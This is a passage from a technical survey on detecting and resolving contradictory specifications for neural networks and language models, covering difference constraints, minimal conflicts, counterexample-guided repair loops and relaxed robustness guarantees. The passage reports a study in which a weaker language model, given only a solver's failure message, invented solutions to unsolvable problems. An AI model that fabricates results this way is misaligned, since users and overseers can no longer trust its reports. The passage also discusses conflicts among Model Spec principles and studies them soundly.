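- Fairness: b and c differ by at most 0.05, because B and C are similar.
- Cap: c is at most 0.6.

The floor and monotonicity make b at least 0.7, and fairness then makes c at least 0.65. That is 0.05 above the cap, so no scores satisfy all four rules. Any three can hold together:

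| Rule removed | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Monotonicity | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Fairness | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Cap | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Checking the rules in pairs or in threes would therefore find nothing wrong.

A computer can find such a conflict by writing each rule as a limit on the difference between two numbers, one of which may be zero:

0 − a ≤ −0.7
a − b ≤ 0
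b − c ≤ 0.05
c − 0 ≤ 0.6

Adding the four lines cancels everything on the left and gives 0 ≤ −0.05, which is false. (Fairness also requires c − b ≤ 0.05, but the contradiction doesn't need it.)

Contradictions of this kind appear as cycles in a graph with one point for each score and one for zero, where each constraint u − v ≤ w is an arrow from v to u with length w. The four constraints form the cycle 0 → c → b → a → 0, whose length is 0.6 + 0.05 + 0 − 0.7 = −0.05. A system of difference constraints has a solution exactly when its graph has no cycle of negative length. If there is a negative cycle, adding its constraints gives a contradiction, as above. If there is none, we can find a solution by adding a starting point with an arrow of length 0 to every other point and setting each number to the length of the shortest path from the start to its point. The shortest path to u is never longer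 than the shortest path to v plus the arrow from v to u, so every constraint holds. Subtracting the zero point's value from all the numbers then sets that point back to zero. The Bellman–Ford algorithm finds a negative cycle or a solution in time proportional to the number of points times the number of arrows.

Many of the requirements in earlier sections have this form, including monotonicity, Lipschitz conditions and numerical labels, so they can all be tested together with one graph. Fairness criteria that compare group averages involve many outputs, so they need a general linear program. If a set of linear inequalities has no solution, Farkas's lemma guarantees that some weighted sum of them gives a contradiction like 0 ≤ −0.05. The inequalities with nonzero weights form a conflict.

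### From infeasible to a minimal conflict

In a specification with hundreds of rules, an engineer needs to know which ones conflict. A minimal conflict is a set of rules, like the four lending rules, that cannot all hold but becomes satisfiable if any one of them is removed. *From Errors to Proofs* (Sarkar, 2026) describes deletion filtering, the simplest way to find one. The algorithm starts with all the rules and tries removing each in turn, putting a rule back only if the rest become satisfiable without it. The rules left at the end form a minimal conflict, found with at most one satisfiability check per rule.

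The result depends on the order in which the algorithm tries removing the rules. Suppose the lender adds a fifth rule, a floor of 0.65 on c, which directly contradicts the cap. If the algorithm tries removing the original four rules in the order listed and then the new floor, it discards the floor on a, monotonicity and fairness, because the cap and the floor on c still conflict without them. It returns the cap and the floor on c. If it tries removing the floor on c first, it discards that rule and returns the original four.

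Solvers can speed up deletion filtering by returning an unsatisfiable core, a contradictory subset of the rules that may still contain unnecessary ones. Filtering can then start from the core instead of the whole specification. Junker's QuickXplain method divides the rules into groups and can discard many at once. It also lets the user say which rules matter most.

Sarkar tested whether a minimal conflict is more useful than a bare report of failure. Language models translated 77 scheduling, seating and similar problems into formal constraints, and a solver looked for solutions. When it found none, the model received either the solver's failure message or a minimal conflict and could revise its constraints. Only 14 of the problems really had no solution. On these, a weaker model invented a solution 79 percent of the time when given only the message, and 7 percent of the time when given the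 minimal conflict. A stronger model made no such errors with either kind of feedback.

A minimal conflict does not show which of its rules is wrong. In one of Sarkar's examples, a roster for six workers, the conflict consisted of the staffing requirement for the last day and the six limits on individual workers' shifts. The model had to reread the problem to discover that it had made the staffing requirement too strict.

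### The fewest rules to drop

A specification can contain a huge number of minimal conflicts. Suppose a chain of similar applicants connects someone who must score high to someone who must score low, and at each of 20 steps the chain can pass through either of two people. Each of the roughly one million possible routes can produce a separate minimal conflict.

Removing a set of rules makes the specification satisfiable exactly when the set contains at least one rule from every minimal conflict. Such a set is called a hitting set. Any minimal conflict with no rule in the set remains after the removal. If there is none, the remaining rules are satisfiable, because every finite unsatisfiable set of rules contains a minimal conflict. When every minimal conflict has two members, as in the conflict graph for two labeled classes, a hitting set is the same as a vertex cover.

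The five lending rules contain two minimal conflicts, and the cap is in both, so dropping it resolves them. A lender that wants to keep the cap must instead drop the floor on c and one of the other three rules. *Efficiently Explaining CSPs with Unsatisfiable Subset Optimization* (2021) states that the minimal conflicts are, in turn, the minimal hitting sets of the minimal repairs. *Generalizing Redundancy in Propositional Logic* (2012) traces this result to Reiter's work on finding faulty components, in which a minimal repair is a "minimal diagnosis".

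An algorithm can find the smallest repair without listing every conflict. Each time it finds a conflict, it computes the smallest set of rules that includes at least one from every conflict found so far, drops that set, and tests the remaining rules. Suppose it first finds the lender's four-rule conflict and drops the floor on a. The remaining rules still conflict, and the solver returns a second conflict, between the cap and the floor on c. The cap is the only rule in both conflicts, so the algorithm drops it instead, and the remaining rules can all be satisfied. No smaller repair exists, because any repair must drop a rule from every conflict found, and the algorithm chose the smallest set that does so. Finding a smallest hitting set is NP-hard in general, so this method can be slow when conflicts are numerous and large.

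The smallest repair may be the wrong one. If the cap exists for safety and the other rules are preferences, the lender can give the cap more weight than any two other rules combined and look for the repair with the lowest total weight, which will keep the cap. The lender can also loosen a rule instead of dropping it. For example, raising the fairness tolerance from 0.05 to 0.10 resolves the original four-rule conflict.

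### What a sample of inputs can prove

A conflict among finitely many inputs proves that the whole specification is infeasible, because a function that satisfied it everywhere would also satisfy it at those inputs. Finding no conflict in a sample does not prove that the specification is feasible. If the lender's data included A and C but nobody like B, the four-rule conflict would not appear until someone like B applied, because no rule compares A with C directly.

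Sometimes a formula can replace the missing input. Suppose scores must rise with income and with length of credit history, and may change by at most 0.5 per unit of distance. Let A have income 2 and history 1, and let C have income 1.9 and history 2. Neither applicant is higher in both features, so monotonicity alone doesn't limit the difference between their scores. They are about 1 unit apart, so the limit on change alone allows their scores to differ by about 0.5. But an applicant B with income 2 and history 2 must score at least as high as A, and is only 0.1 away from C. So A can score at most 0.05 more than C.

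In general, if f must rise with every feature and change by at most L per unit of distance, then for any two inputs x and x′

f(x) ≤ f(x′) + L · ‖(x − x′)⁺‖,

where (x − x′)⁺ replaces every negative difference with zero. For numerical labels, checking this inequality for every pair of examples is both necessary and sufficient when the inputs range over all real vectors and distance is Euclidean or the largest change in any coordinate. The function that fits the labels is the smallest of the values y_i + L · ‖(x − x_i)⁺‖, by the same argument as for the McShane extension.

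For pointwise rules, a solver can examine entire regions, so it can prove that no conflict exists. Random sampling would almost never find the point where two regions meet if they meet only at x = 0.5. Relational rules are harder to check at scale because a data set with 50,000 examples has about 1.25 billion pairs. A practical check therefore needs to leave out constraints that follow from others. For monotonicity in a single feature, for instance, comparing neighbours in sorted order is enough.

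### Consistency checks before training

Neural-network verification has little support for these checks. Cordeiro and colleagues explain that VNN-LIB, the standard language for writing properties, has no formally defined meaning and cannot express relational properties without special tooling. It describes individual queries, so a verifier that answers them one at a time may never check two conflicting rules together. Conflicts are also hard to spot by eye, because one line of mathematics about an image classifier can become a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB. Newer languages such as Vehicle and CAISAR are more expressive, and Vehicle checks that the sizes of inputs and outputs match. This check catches a rule that refers to an eleventh class in a ten-class network, but not two rules that require different classes for the same input. The five features on which Cordeiro and colleagues compare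 tools do not include consistency of the rules.

Hardware engineers have more direct tools. *FCP* (2026) checks formal hardware specifications for conflicts and for vacuous rules, whose triggering condition can never occur. Network rules can be vacuous too. If a typing error puts a lower limit above an upper limit, the rule covers no inputs, so every network satisfies it and it never conflicts with another rule. The conflicts that *FCP* reports are real, but it can miss others. A simpler definition of conflict produced dozens of false alarms on a consistent specification, because it also flagged situations that the specification deliberately excluded. A check on network rules could raise similar false alarms if the regions of two rules overlap only at physically impossible inputs, so it should first exclude those inputs.

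Rules in ordinary language need a different kind of check. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) describes a process in which a language model compares each change to a set of labeling rules with the rest of the document and with other rule sets. A person then accepts or rejects the change, and the instructions for labelers are regenerated from the approved text. This can prevent contradictory labels, but only if the model detects the conflicts. *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (2026) tested whether two models could identify which existing coding rules conflicted with a new one. In one case with a real conflict, neither model found it in five attempts, although rerunning the program on a recorded input exposed it immediately. On eleven pairs of deliberately opposed rules, one model identified nine and the other five.

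Requiring a model to justify each conflict it reports reduces false alarms. In *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, a model had to describe a situation in which the two rules apply, argue that no reply satisfies both, and explain why the surrounding text does not resolve the problem. It reported 13 candidate conflicts in OpenAI's Model Spec, and reviewers confirmed five. Without these requirements, the same model reported 221 candidates, and reviewers confirmed three.

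### Colliding principles in language-model specifications

Conflicts between written principles are harder to prove than conflicts between inequalities. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated over 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values and compared the replies of twelve models. Three of the twelve, including one of OpenAI's, also judged whether the replies from the five OpenAI models followed the Model Spec. By majority vote, the judges flagged all five replies as violations or ambiguous for 9.7 percent of the requests on which the five models disagreed most, compared with 0.7 percent of those on which they disagreed least. Some of these requests exposed conflicting principles, because refusing went against "assume best intentions" and helping went against safety restrictions. But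 five bad replies do not prove that no good reply exists, and any two judges agreed only about 70 percent of the time. The test can also miss a contradiction if the models all resolve it the same way. Reading the text avoids that problem but still relies on judgment. One of the five confirmed conflicts in the Model Spec involves a parent who has put a child at risk and asks for reassurance. One principle permits polite reassurance and another forbids flattery, so a reply that withholds the reassurance satisfies both. Proving infeasibility requires ruling out every possible output, which is possible only if the rules define exactly which outputs they permit.

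## What a repair loop does when no solution exists

Counterexample-guided repair alternates between a verifier, which searches for an input where the network breaks a rule, and a removal step, which changes the network to correct its output there. The loop cannot succeed if no network can satisfy the specification. But it can also fail when a solution exists, and the two failures often look the same.

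### The full problem and its finite versions

Boetius and colleagues measure compliance with a satisfaction function g(θ, x), which is negative exactly when the output of a network with weights θ at input x breaks the rule. The full repair problem is to minimise the loss J(θ) while keeping g(θ, x) at or above zero for every x in X, the set of inputs that the rule covers. X usually has infinitely many members, so the loop solves a finite problem with the same objective but constraints only at the counterexamples x₁, …, x_N found so far. The verifier then searches X for the input where g is lowest. If g is negative there, the loop adds that input to the counterexamples and continues. Otherwise, it stops.

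If the constraints on a finite set of inputs have no solution, the full problem has none either, but the full problem can lack a solution even when every finite set has one. For example, no number θ satisfies θ ≥ x for every real x, but for any finite list of x values, the largest value satisfies all the constraints. This can also happen when the inputs are bounded. Suppose a specification requires a continuous network to switch classes abruptly at 0.5. No continuous network can do this, but any finite list of inputs leaves a gap in which the network can switch gradually.

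Under stronger conditions, if no network satisfies the whole specification, the loop must reach an unsolvable finite problem after finitely many rounds. The conditions are that the weights and the inputs each stay within a closed, bounded set, g is continuous, and the verifier always returns the worst violation. If every finite problem had a solution, the loop would keep producing counterexamples, and because X is bounded, new ones would eventually lie very close to old ones. The network already complies at the old ones, so the violations at the new ones would shrink towards zero. Some sequence of the repaired networks would then converge to a network that satisfies the whole specification, which contradicts the assumption that none exists.

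Someone still has to recognise that the finite problem is unsolvable. Retraining cannot show this, because a failed run does not rule out success with other settings.

### Termination

Boetius and colleagues ask whether the loop always stops when a solution exists:

| Model and rule | Guaranteed to stop? |
|---|---|
| Linear model, linear rule, bounded region with flat sides | yes |
| Single ReLU or sigmoid neuron, linear rule, box-shaped region | yes |
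| Neural network, bounded region | unknown |
| Neural network, unbounded region | no |
| Any model, with a verifier that stops at the first counterexample | no |

In the linear case, the loop also determines whether a solution exists. The worst violation of a linear rule is always at a corner of the region, and once a corner is on the list, the rule cannot be violated there again. The loop therefore either succeeds or reaches a finite problem with no solution after at most as many rounds as there are corners. For the database index models, which take a single number as input, each rule has only two corners.

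For unbounded regions, Boetius and colleagues give a solvable problem on which the loop moves ever further from the solution. Writing [z]⁺ for the larger of z and 0, the task is to

minimise [−θ]⁺ subject to: [θ − x]⁺ + [−θ]⁺ ≥ 1 for every real x.

The best solution is θ = −1, with a loss of 1. The loop starts at some θ ≥ 0, where the loss is zero, and the verifier returns a counterexample x ≥ θ. Raising θ to x + 1 removes this counterexample and keeps the loss at zero, while moving to −1 would increase the loss to 1, so the loop raises θ. The verifier then finds a larger x, and this repeats forever.

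If the verifier stops at the first counterexample it finds, the loop can run forever without reaching a solution, even in a tiny problem that has one. Suppose θ must be at least x for every x from 0 to 1, and the loop looks for the θ closest to zero. If the verifier returns the worst counterexample, x = 1, the loop immediately finds the solution θ = 1. But if it returns 1/6, 1/4, 3/10 and so on, always staying below 1/2, θ also stays below 1/2 forever.

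A repair loop can therefore keep finding counterexamples forever even when there is no contradiction. Boetius and colleagues found that stopping each search before it found the worst violation usually made repair faster on ACAS Xu and MNIST networks. Searching for the worst violation is more useful when an engineer suspects a contradiction, because the guarantee that the loop will reach a finite problem with no solution depends on it.

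### Retraining with growing penalties

SpecRepair, the tool from Bauer-Marquart and colleagues, removes counterexamples by retraining. It adds a penalty to the training loss for each violation and doubles the penalty's weight whenever the counterexample remains after a round of training. This inner loop ends only when the network satisfies the specification at every counterexample on the list, and it has no stopping condition for contradictions.

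Suppose that, at the same input, one rule requires class A to score at least 1 higher than class B, and another requires B to score at least 1 higher than A. Let d be A's score minus B's. The violations are [1 − d]⁺ and [1 + d]⁺, which add up to at least 2. With equal weights, every d from −1 to 1 gives the same total penalty, so the ordinary training loss determines d within that range. If it slightly favours A, training settles at d = 1. The repair loop then doubles the weight on B's rule, which is violated, and training moves to d = −1. This violates A's rule, so the loop doubles its weight, and the weights are equal again. After 40 rounds both weights exceed a million, and the ordinary loss has little effect on training. The network may then lose accuracy on inputs far from the conflict.

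A violation that keeps moving between the same two rules, while the total violation never falls below a fixed amount, is a better sign of a contradiction than a long running time. But this pattern appears only if the list of counterexamples applies both rules to the same input, and SpecRepair pairs each counterexample with the rule it violates. If one rule requires class A and another requires class B for every input between 0.4 and 0.6, the list may require B at 0.45 and A at 0.55. A flexible network can satisfy both requirements, and the verifier then finds new counterexamples in between. The network may be able to satisfy every finite list even though the rules contradict each other throughout the region. Adding each counterexample under every rule that covers it exposes the contradiction at once.

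Rules that accept ties can hide a contradiction. SpecRepair counts a robustness rule as satisfied if the correct class has the highest score, even when another class ties with it. A network that gives all classes the same score at every input therefore satisfies every robustness rule at any radius, and a verifier would confirm this. Where rules contradict each other, the penalties push the scores towards such ties. Requiring the correct class to outscore every other class by a fixed margin prevents this false success.

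Timeouts and lost accuracy are weak evidence that no solution exists, because they are common on solvable problems. SpecRepair failed to produce a verified repair for five of the 33 ACAS Xu networks that violated property 2. A competing tool, nRepair, which sends violating inputs to a modified copy of the network, failed on four others, so all 33 problems had a solution. On an MNIST network, SpecRepair repaired all ten groups of ten images, while nRepair repaired none. SpecRepair's repairs lowered test accuracy from 97.8 percent to a median of 93.1 percent. The radius was 0.03, less than a tenth of the limit for MNIST's training images, so a contradiction is very unlikely to have caused the loss.

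### Adding corrected examples

Another approach turns counterexamples into new training data. In *Automated Synthesis of Certified Neural Networks*, Zavatteri, Bresolin and Navarin keep the violating input, move the output to the nearest permitted value and add the pair to the training set, along with noisy variations that also comply. They then train a new network from scratch.

The networks score how appropriate eight actions are for a household robot, based on human judgments. One rule requires mopping the floor to have the lowest score when a child is within 0.6 metres, and about 1.5 percent of the data violate it. Another requires mopping near a person to score no higher than mopping near an animal, and about 2.7 percent of the data violate it. The repair loop still succeeded in all 30 runs, which covered both rules, five network shapes and three learning rates. The labels were only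 part of the loss, so the corrected examples could outweigh them. One run added 118,480 pairs to the original 8,840.

That run shows that a loop's slow progress can be misleading. A network with six hidden layers of nine units, trained at a learning rate of 0.0001, needed 136 rounds and more than 14 hours to satisfy the rule about people and animals, and its test loss rose from 0.06 to 0.161. With a learning rate of 0.01, the same architecture satisfied the same rule after nine rounds, and its final loss was 0.066. The conflict between the rule and the labels can therefore account for a loss of at most 0.066, and the rest of the 0.161 came from training.

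Zavatteri and colleagues consider only "realizable" properties, meaning those that some function satisfies. If a rule permitted no output at some input, their correction step would reveal this as soon as the verifier returned that input, because there would be no permitted value to move to. For relational rules, the step corrects one pair of inputs at a time, so it can miss a contradiction that involves a chain of pairs.

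### When a solver reports "infeasible"

Some repair methods can prove that no solution exists, but only for the changes they allow. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, reduce the repair of one layer to a linear program. Normally, changing a weight affects both which ReLU units are active and what the active ones compute, so the output does not change linearly. Sotoudeh and Thakur avoid this by using two copies of the network, one to determine which units are active and a second to compute the output. If they edit only one layer of the second copy, the output at any given input changes linearly with the edit.

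For ReLU networks, this also works for rules that cover infinitely many inputs. The network is linear within each of finitely many regions, and the edit leaves those regions unchanged, so checking their corners is enough. The solver then either finds the smallest edit to the chosen layer or proves that none exists.

A small example from the paper shows why "infeasible" applies only to the permitted edit. The network returns −0.5 at input 0.5 and −1 at input 1.5. The repair must bring the first output between −1 and −0.8 and the second between −0.2 and 0. If a, b and c are changes to three parameters in the first layer, the new outputs are

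−0.5 − 0.5a and −1 − 1.5a + 1.5b + c.

If only a can change, a must be between 0.6 and 1 to meet the requirement at 0.5. The output at 1.5 is then between −2.5 and −1.9, so the linear program is infeasible. If b can change too, there is a solution with a = 0.6 and b of about 1.13.

Whether a solution exists can also depend on which layer is repaired. When Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired an image classifier on 752 photographs, most of which it had misclassified, they tried each of ten layers separately. Seven could be repaired, two had no solution and one ran out of time. On an ACAS Xu network that violated property 8, only the last layer had a solution. Property 8 permits either of two advisories, but a linear program cannot express "one or the other", so they used a stricter rule that required, at each corner, whichever of the two the original network scored higher. An infeasible result under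 the stricter rule does not prove that the original rule is infeasible.

Even for the chosen layer, the proof covers only edits to the two-copy network. An ordinary edit to a hidden layer also changes which later units are active, and the linear program does not include those changes. If no activation function follows the last layer, both kinds of edit to that layer have the same effect, so the proof covers both.

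Other methods never report infeasibility because their constraints always have a solution. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) requires a network to give the same decision to everyone in a group of similar people, but lets the solver choose which decision. The method adjusts the earlier layers, then repairs the last one with a mixed-integer program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. As in the repair method of Fu and colleagues, setting that layer's weights to zero always satisfies the constraints, so the program has a solution even if similar people have different labels.

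Their method removed all unfairness from the groups it repaired and lowered accuracy by 2.27 percentage points on average. On the German Credit data, accuracy fell from 72.67 to 69.67 percent, and the repaired networks made no unfair decisions on the data or on 100,000 random inputs. About 70 percent of the applicants are good credit risks, so a classifier that approved everyone would score about the same on accuracy and fairness. The share of applicants who receive each decision would show whether the repaired networks give nearly everyone the same one.

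Approximations can also make a solvable problem look infeasible. Ma and colleagues enclose the hidden-layer values of similar people in a larger set that is easier to handle. In their example, a simple enclosure allows two hidden units to both equal 14, which no real input can cause. Their constraints still have a constant solution, so the approximation only makes the edit larger than necessary. If the labels were also hard constraints, guarding against impossible values could leave no solution.

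### Separating the possible causes

Suppose a loop keeps returning counterexamples about halfway between an example of class A at 0 and an example of class B at 1. The correct class must win by at least 1 throughout the robustness radius. Three slightly different radii can produce this behaviour:

| Radius | Distance between examples and twice the radius | Where counterexamples appear | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
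| 0.6 | 1 is less than 1.2 | between 0.4 and 0.6 | contradiction over a region |
| 0.5 | 1 equals 1.0 | closer and closer to 0.5 | contradiction at one input |
| 0.49 | 1 is greater than 0.98 | just below 0.49 or just above 0.51 | network or training |

**The specification and labels can be checked without the network.** Comparing the distance between the examples with twice the radius identifies both contradictions immediately. Looking only at the counterexamples could miss the contradiction at radius 0.5, because a counterexample at 0.499 is within the radius of A but not of B, so it has only one required class. A verifier that returns the worst violation would usually find 0.5 itself, since the lead of A's class normally shrinks towards B.

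For a more complicated specification, you can replace the network with one free output variable for each input on the list and solve for values that satisfy every rule and hard label covering those inputs, including rules that compare them with one another. If there is no solution, no function satisfies the specification, and a minimal conflict shows which requirements are responsible. An automated loop should receive that conflict rather than just a failure message. In Sarkar's tests, bare failure messages often led the weaker model to invent solutions to impossible problems.

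The same test helps to interpret an infeasible linear program for a single layer. The solver can identify a small set of inputs whose constraints conflict when only that layer can change. If outputs chosen freely for those inputs can satisfy the constraints, the repair failed because it was restricted to one layer.

**Enlarging the network** can make a repair possible. If outputs chosen without regard to the network can satisfy every rule on the list, a large enough ReLU network can fit them. At radius 0.49, A's lead must fall from at least 1 to at most −1 between 0.49 and 0.51, which requires a slope of at least 100. If training caps every weight at 5, a network with one unit per layer can reach a slope of only 5 with one layer, so the repair fails. With three layers it can reach 125, so the repair can succeed.

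The required slope also helps distinguish the radii. At a radius of 0.49, it never needs to exceed 100. At 0.5, counterexamples at 0.499 and 0.501 require a slope of 1,000, and closer pairs require steeper slopes. If the loop solves each finite problem but needs ever steeper functions, the engineer should check whether regions with opposite requirements touch.

If a much larger network still cannot fit the list, training is the likely cause, and it makes sense to change the optimiser. In Sotoudeh and Thakur's example, a network had to keep the correct class along 50 lines, each running from a clean MNIST image to a foggy version of the same image. Fine-tuning with a learning rate of 0.05 ran for 1,000 epochs and ended with accuracy near chance, which could easily be mistaken for the result of a contradictory specification. With a learning rate of 0.01, it fitted all the sampled points in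 less than a second. The linear program, which has no learning rate, found a repair that provably holds along all 50 lines.

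## Relaxing the specification

Once a solver has confirmed that requirements contradict each other, someone has to change them by deleting or relabeling examples, dropping whole rules, or keeping every requirement in a weaker form. Weakening the requirements preserves part of the original protection, and how much depends on the kind of relaxation.

### Covering fewer inputs

A single robustness radius has to suit the closest pair of differently labeled examples in the whole data set. Giving each example its own radius removes that limit. Let D_i be the distance from example i to the nearest example with a different label, and choose any radius r_i below D_i/2. If examples i and j have different labels, neither D_i nor D_j can exceed the distance between them, so

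r_i + r_j < D_i/2 + D_j/2 ≤ ‖x_i − x_j‖.

Their balls therefore cannot overlap, and the nearest-neighbour rule is correct throughout both. Here are the five points on a line again, with a target radius of 0.6:

| Example | Class | Distance to the other class | Radius it can have |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 1.0 | just under 0.5 |
| 1.0 | B | 0.6 | just under 0.3 |
| 1.6 | A | 0.6 | just under 0.3 |
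| 3.0 | B | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| 3.4 | B | 1.8 | 0.6 |

Deleting the example at 1.0 would let the other four keep the full radius. With individual radii, all five keep some protection, but three have less than the target. Two differently labeled examples can have unequal radii, as long as the radii add up to less than the distance between the examples. If B means "obstacle ahead", the example at 1.0 could have a radius of 0.5, which leaves just under 0.1 for the one at 1.6.

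The relaxed specification guarantees the correct class only within each example's own radius. Sensor noise and attackers do not become weaker where examples are close together, so if the original radius of 0.6 described a real disturbance, that disturbance can still change the answer at 1.0. Individual radii also cannot resolve the contradiction between identical examples with different labels.

Another option is to keep the radius and exclude the inputs where requirements conflict. With an A example at 0, a B example at 1 and a radius of 0.6, the two balls share the inputs from 0.4 to 0.6. If the specification excludes that interval, a continuous network can switch classes inside it. The network must still be correct at every input within 0.6 of only one of the examples. In the excluded interval it may return anything, including a third class that is wrong for both examples. A rule that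 permits only A or B there prevents this without bringing back the contradiction.

An engineer can also start from a trained network and look for the largest region around an input in which its answer provably stays the same. If the region is a ball, the engineer can search for the largest radius by binary search, checking each candidate with a verifier. But the nearest decision boundary limits a ball in every direction, even if the other boundaries are far away. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen's *Maximal Robust Neural Network Specifications via Oracle-guided Numerical Optimization* presents MaRVeL, a tool that searches for boxes that can have a different width in each input dimension. MaRVeL proposes a box, and a verifier finds the points in it where the predicted class has the smallest lead. The tool uses the gradients at those points to determine where the box can grow. If the verifier finds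 a counterexample, the tool returns to the last verified box and stops expanding in the directions responsible.

On a two-dimensional data set, the average diameter of MaRVeL's boxes was 93 percent of the optimum, compared with at most 26 percent for earlier methods. On larger data sets, its boxes were on average 5.1 times as large as those of earlier methods, but took about 20 times as long to compute. A sound verifier checks every box MaRVeL returns, so a poor search can make a box too small but not unsafe.

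These boxes describe what the network does, and any network passes a specification derived from its own behaviour. A network that always returned A would have the largest possible box around every A example. The boxes are evidence of safety only if the engineer decides beforehand how large they must be.

### Accepting more answers

Any set of pointwise rules can be satisfied if the network is allowed to return "no answer" at every input. Ordinary answers must still obey the original rules. But a network that always abstains would comply, as with the globally robust networks of Leino and colleagues, so the guarantee needs a limit on how often the network abstains. It also needs a plan for what to do when the network abstains, because a photo archive can leave a picture unlabeled, but an aircraft in flight still needs advice.

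A partial answer is often enough. If a satellite image shows a highway crossing a river, it may not matter which of the two labels it gets. *Relaxing Local Robustness* (Leino and Fredrikson, 2021) allows the network to guarantee a set of classes instead. The obvious definition, top-k robustness, requires F^k(x), the set of the k classes with the highest scores at x, to stay the same throughout the radius. For a given k, this does not relax ordinary robustness, because the second and third classes may swap places within the radius even if the top class stays the same. The network is then robust for k = 1 but not for k = 2.

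Relaxed top-K robustness requires F^k to stay the same for at least one k up to K. (The paper's printed formula would let k differ between perturbed inputs, which is weaker, but its certification method uses the same k throughout the radius.) Affinity robustness also requires F^k to fit inside a group of classes approved in advance.

For example, a network might score an image 5.0 for highway, 4.8 for river and 2.0 for forest, with all other classes lower. Suppose no difference between two scores can change by more than 1 within the radius. Highway leads river by only 0.2, so the network cannot guarantee "highway". But river leads forest by 2.8, so highway and river must remain the top two, and the network can guarantee "highway or river". An attacker can at most change which of the two comes first.

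If the approved groups do not overlap, conflicts remain only between examples from different groups, because two neighbouring examples from the same group can share an answer set that contains both labels. CIFAR-100, for instance, has 100 classes in 20 groups of five.

Leino and Fredrikson trained networks for each kind of guarantee at a radius of 0.141:

| Data set | What the network guarantees | Label in the guaranteed set | No guarantee |
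|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | one class | 74.9% | 20.4% |
| EuroSAT | one class, possibly grouped with highway and river | 79.8% | 17.0% |
| EuroSAT | any set of up to three classes | 90.8% | 7.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | one class | 28.1% | 64.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | a set within one group of five | 32.3% | 59.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | any set of up to five classes | 36.0% | 56.2% |

Part of the improvement comes from easier scoring, since a set of three classes is more likely to contain the label than a single class. The relaxed training itself may also have helped. On CIFAR-100, the network trained for sets of up to five classes could guarantee a single class on 5 percent of the images for which the standard network could guarantee nothing.

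### Tolerating a share of violations

Probabilistic robustness lets a share κ of the inputs around an example receive a different class. With the A example at 0, the B example at 1 and a radius of 0.6, a classifier that switches at 0.5 is wrong in one twelfth of each ball, so a κ of 10 percent is enough to remove the contradiction.

With more dimensions, a far smaller tolerance can have the same effect. Suppose two images differ by exactly ε in each of 20 pixels and agree everywhere else, with robustness measured by the largest change in any pixel. Their balls overlap by half in each of the 20 dimensions, so they share 1/2²⁰ of their volume, about a millionth. Tolerating one violation in a million makes the two requirements compatible. Random noise would almost never land in the shared region, but an attacker could reach it by averaging the two images.

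Zhang and Sun argue in their follow-up paper that some ordinary robustness survives. If a classifier has the highest possible probabilistic accuracy in n dimensions, they say, each input that passes the test has no harmful changes at all within a smaller box of radius

ε · (1 − (2κ)^(1/n)).

With κ at 10 percent, this is 55 percent of ε in two dimensions but only 0.05 percent in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image. If ε is two pixel levels, the smaller box extends about a thousandth of a level, so it contains no other image with whole-number pixel levels. Even the highest possible accuracy does not guarantee that much. If the data consist of a single example labeled A, a classifier can have perfect probabilistic accuracy while returning B in thin slivers that fill 10 percent of the ball, some of them arbitrarily close to the example.

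On CIFAR-10, with a 10 percent tolerance and a radius of 2/255, the best network that Zhang and Sun tested reached a probabilistic accuracy of 90.6 percent. This is far above the 65 percent that deterministic certificates have reached at the same radius, but it is weak evidence of resistance to attack. Probabilistic robustness is suitable for random disturbances whose distribution resembles the one in the test.

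The permitted share of violations also doesn't limit how severe they are. *Every Sample Counts* (Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro, 2026) points out that a constraint that only has to hold with high probability allows arbitrarily large violations in the rare cases where it doesn't hold. Bounding their size requires slack.

### Three ways to share a shortfall

Slack is the amount by which a requirement may be missed. In the lending example, the rules together required applicant C's score to be at least 0.65 and at most 0.60. Let u be the slack on the floor and v the slack on the cap:

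score ≥ 0.65 − u and score ≤ 0.60 + v.

The two slacks must add up to at least 0.05. The score the lender ends up with depends on how it measures the shortfall, and sometimes on how many rules set the same requirement. The last column of the table adds a second rule, from another department, with the same floor of 0.65.

| What the lender minimises | Score with one floor and one cap | Score with two floors and one cap |
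|---|---|---|
| Sum of the slacks | anything from 0.60 to 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Sum of their squares | 0.625 | 0.633 |
| Largest slack | 0.625 | 0.625 |

Minimising the sum of the slacks tends to put the whole shortfall on a few rules and leave the others intact. When one floor conflicts with one cap, every split of the shortfall gives the same sum, so the slightest difference in weight determines which rule is relaxed. Squaring the slacks spreads the shortfall, because two misses of 0.025 add up to half the penalty of one miss of 0.05, but then neither rule holds as written. With either measure, writing the same rule twice gives it more influence. Minimising the largest slack avoids this, but it also breaks both rules.

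After any of these choices, each rule holds with its bound loosened by its slack. With a score of 0.625, for example, the lender can still promise that C scores no higher than that. If a rule covers infinitely many inputs, its slack must be large enough for the input that violates the original bound most.

### Balancing slack against performance

Slack can also improve a network's performance, since a looser requirement interferes less with fitting the labels. Hounie, Ribeiro and Chamon (2023), in *Resilient Constrained Learning*, let training choose the amount. Let P(u) be the lowest loss the network can reach when the requirement has slack u, and let h(u) be a cost that the engineer sets for that slack. The method relaxes the requirement until the last bit of slack gains exactly as much performance as it costs:

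−P′(u) = h′(u).

With several requirements, the same balance applies to each, and minimising P(u) + h(u) during training finds it. Hounie and colleagues prove that this balance exists if P is convex and is unique if h is strictly convex, even when the original requirements cannot all be satisfied.

The earlier example with the labels f(0) = 1 and f(1) = 5 and the rule "f never increases" shows how this works. With slack u, the rule becomes f(1) ≤ f(0) + u. The best function divides the remaining gap of 4 − u equally between the two labels, so the squared loss is

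P(u) = (4 − u)²/2.

More slack therefore reduces the loss at a rate of 4 − u. If the cost is βu²/2, its rate is βu, and the two rates are equal at

u = 4/(1 + β).

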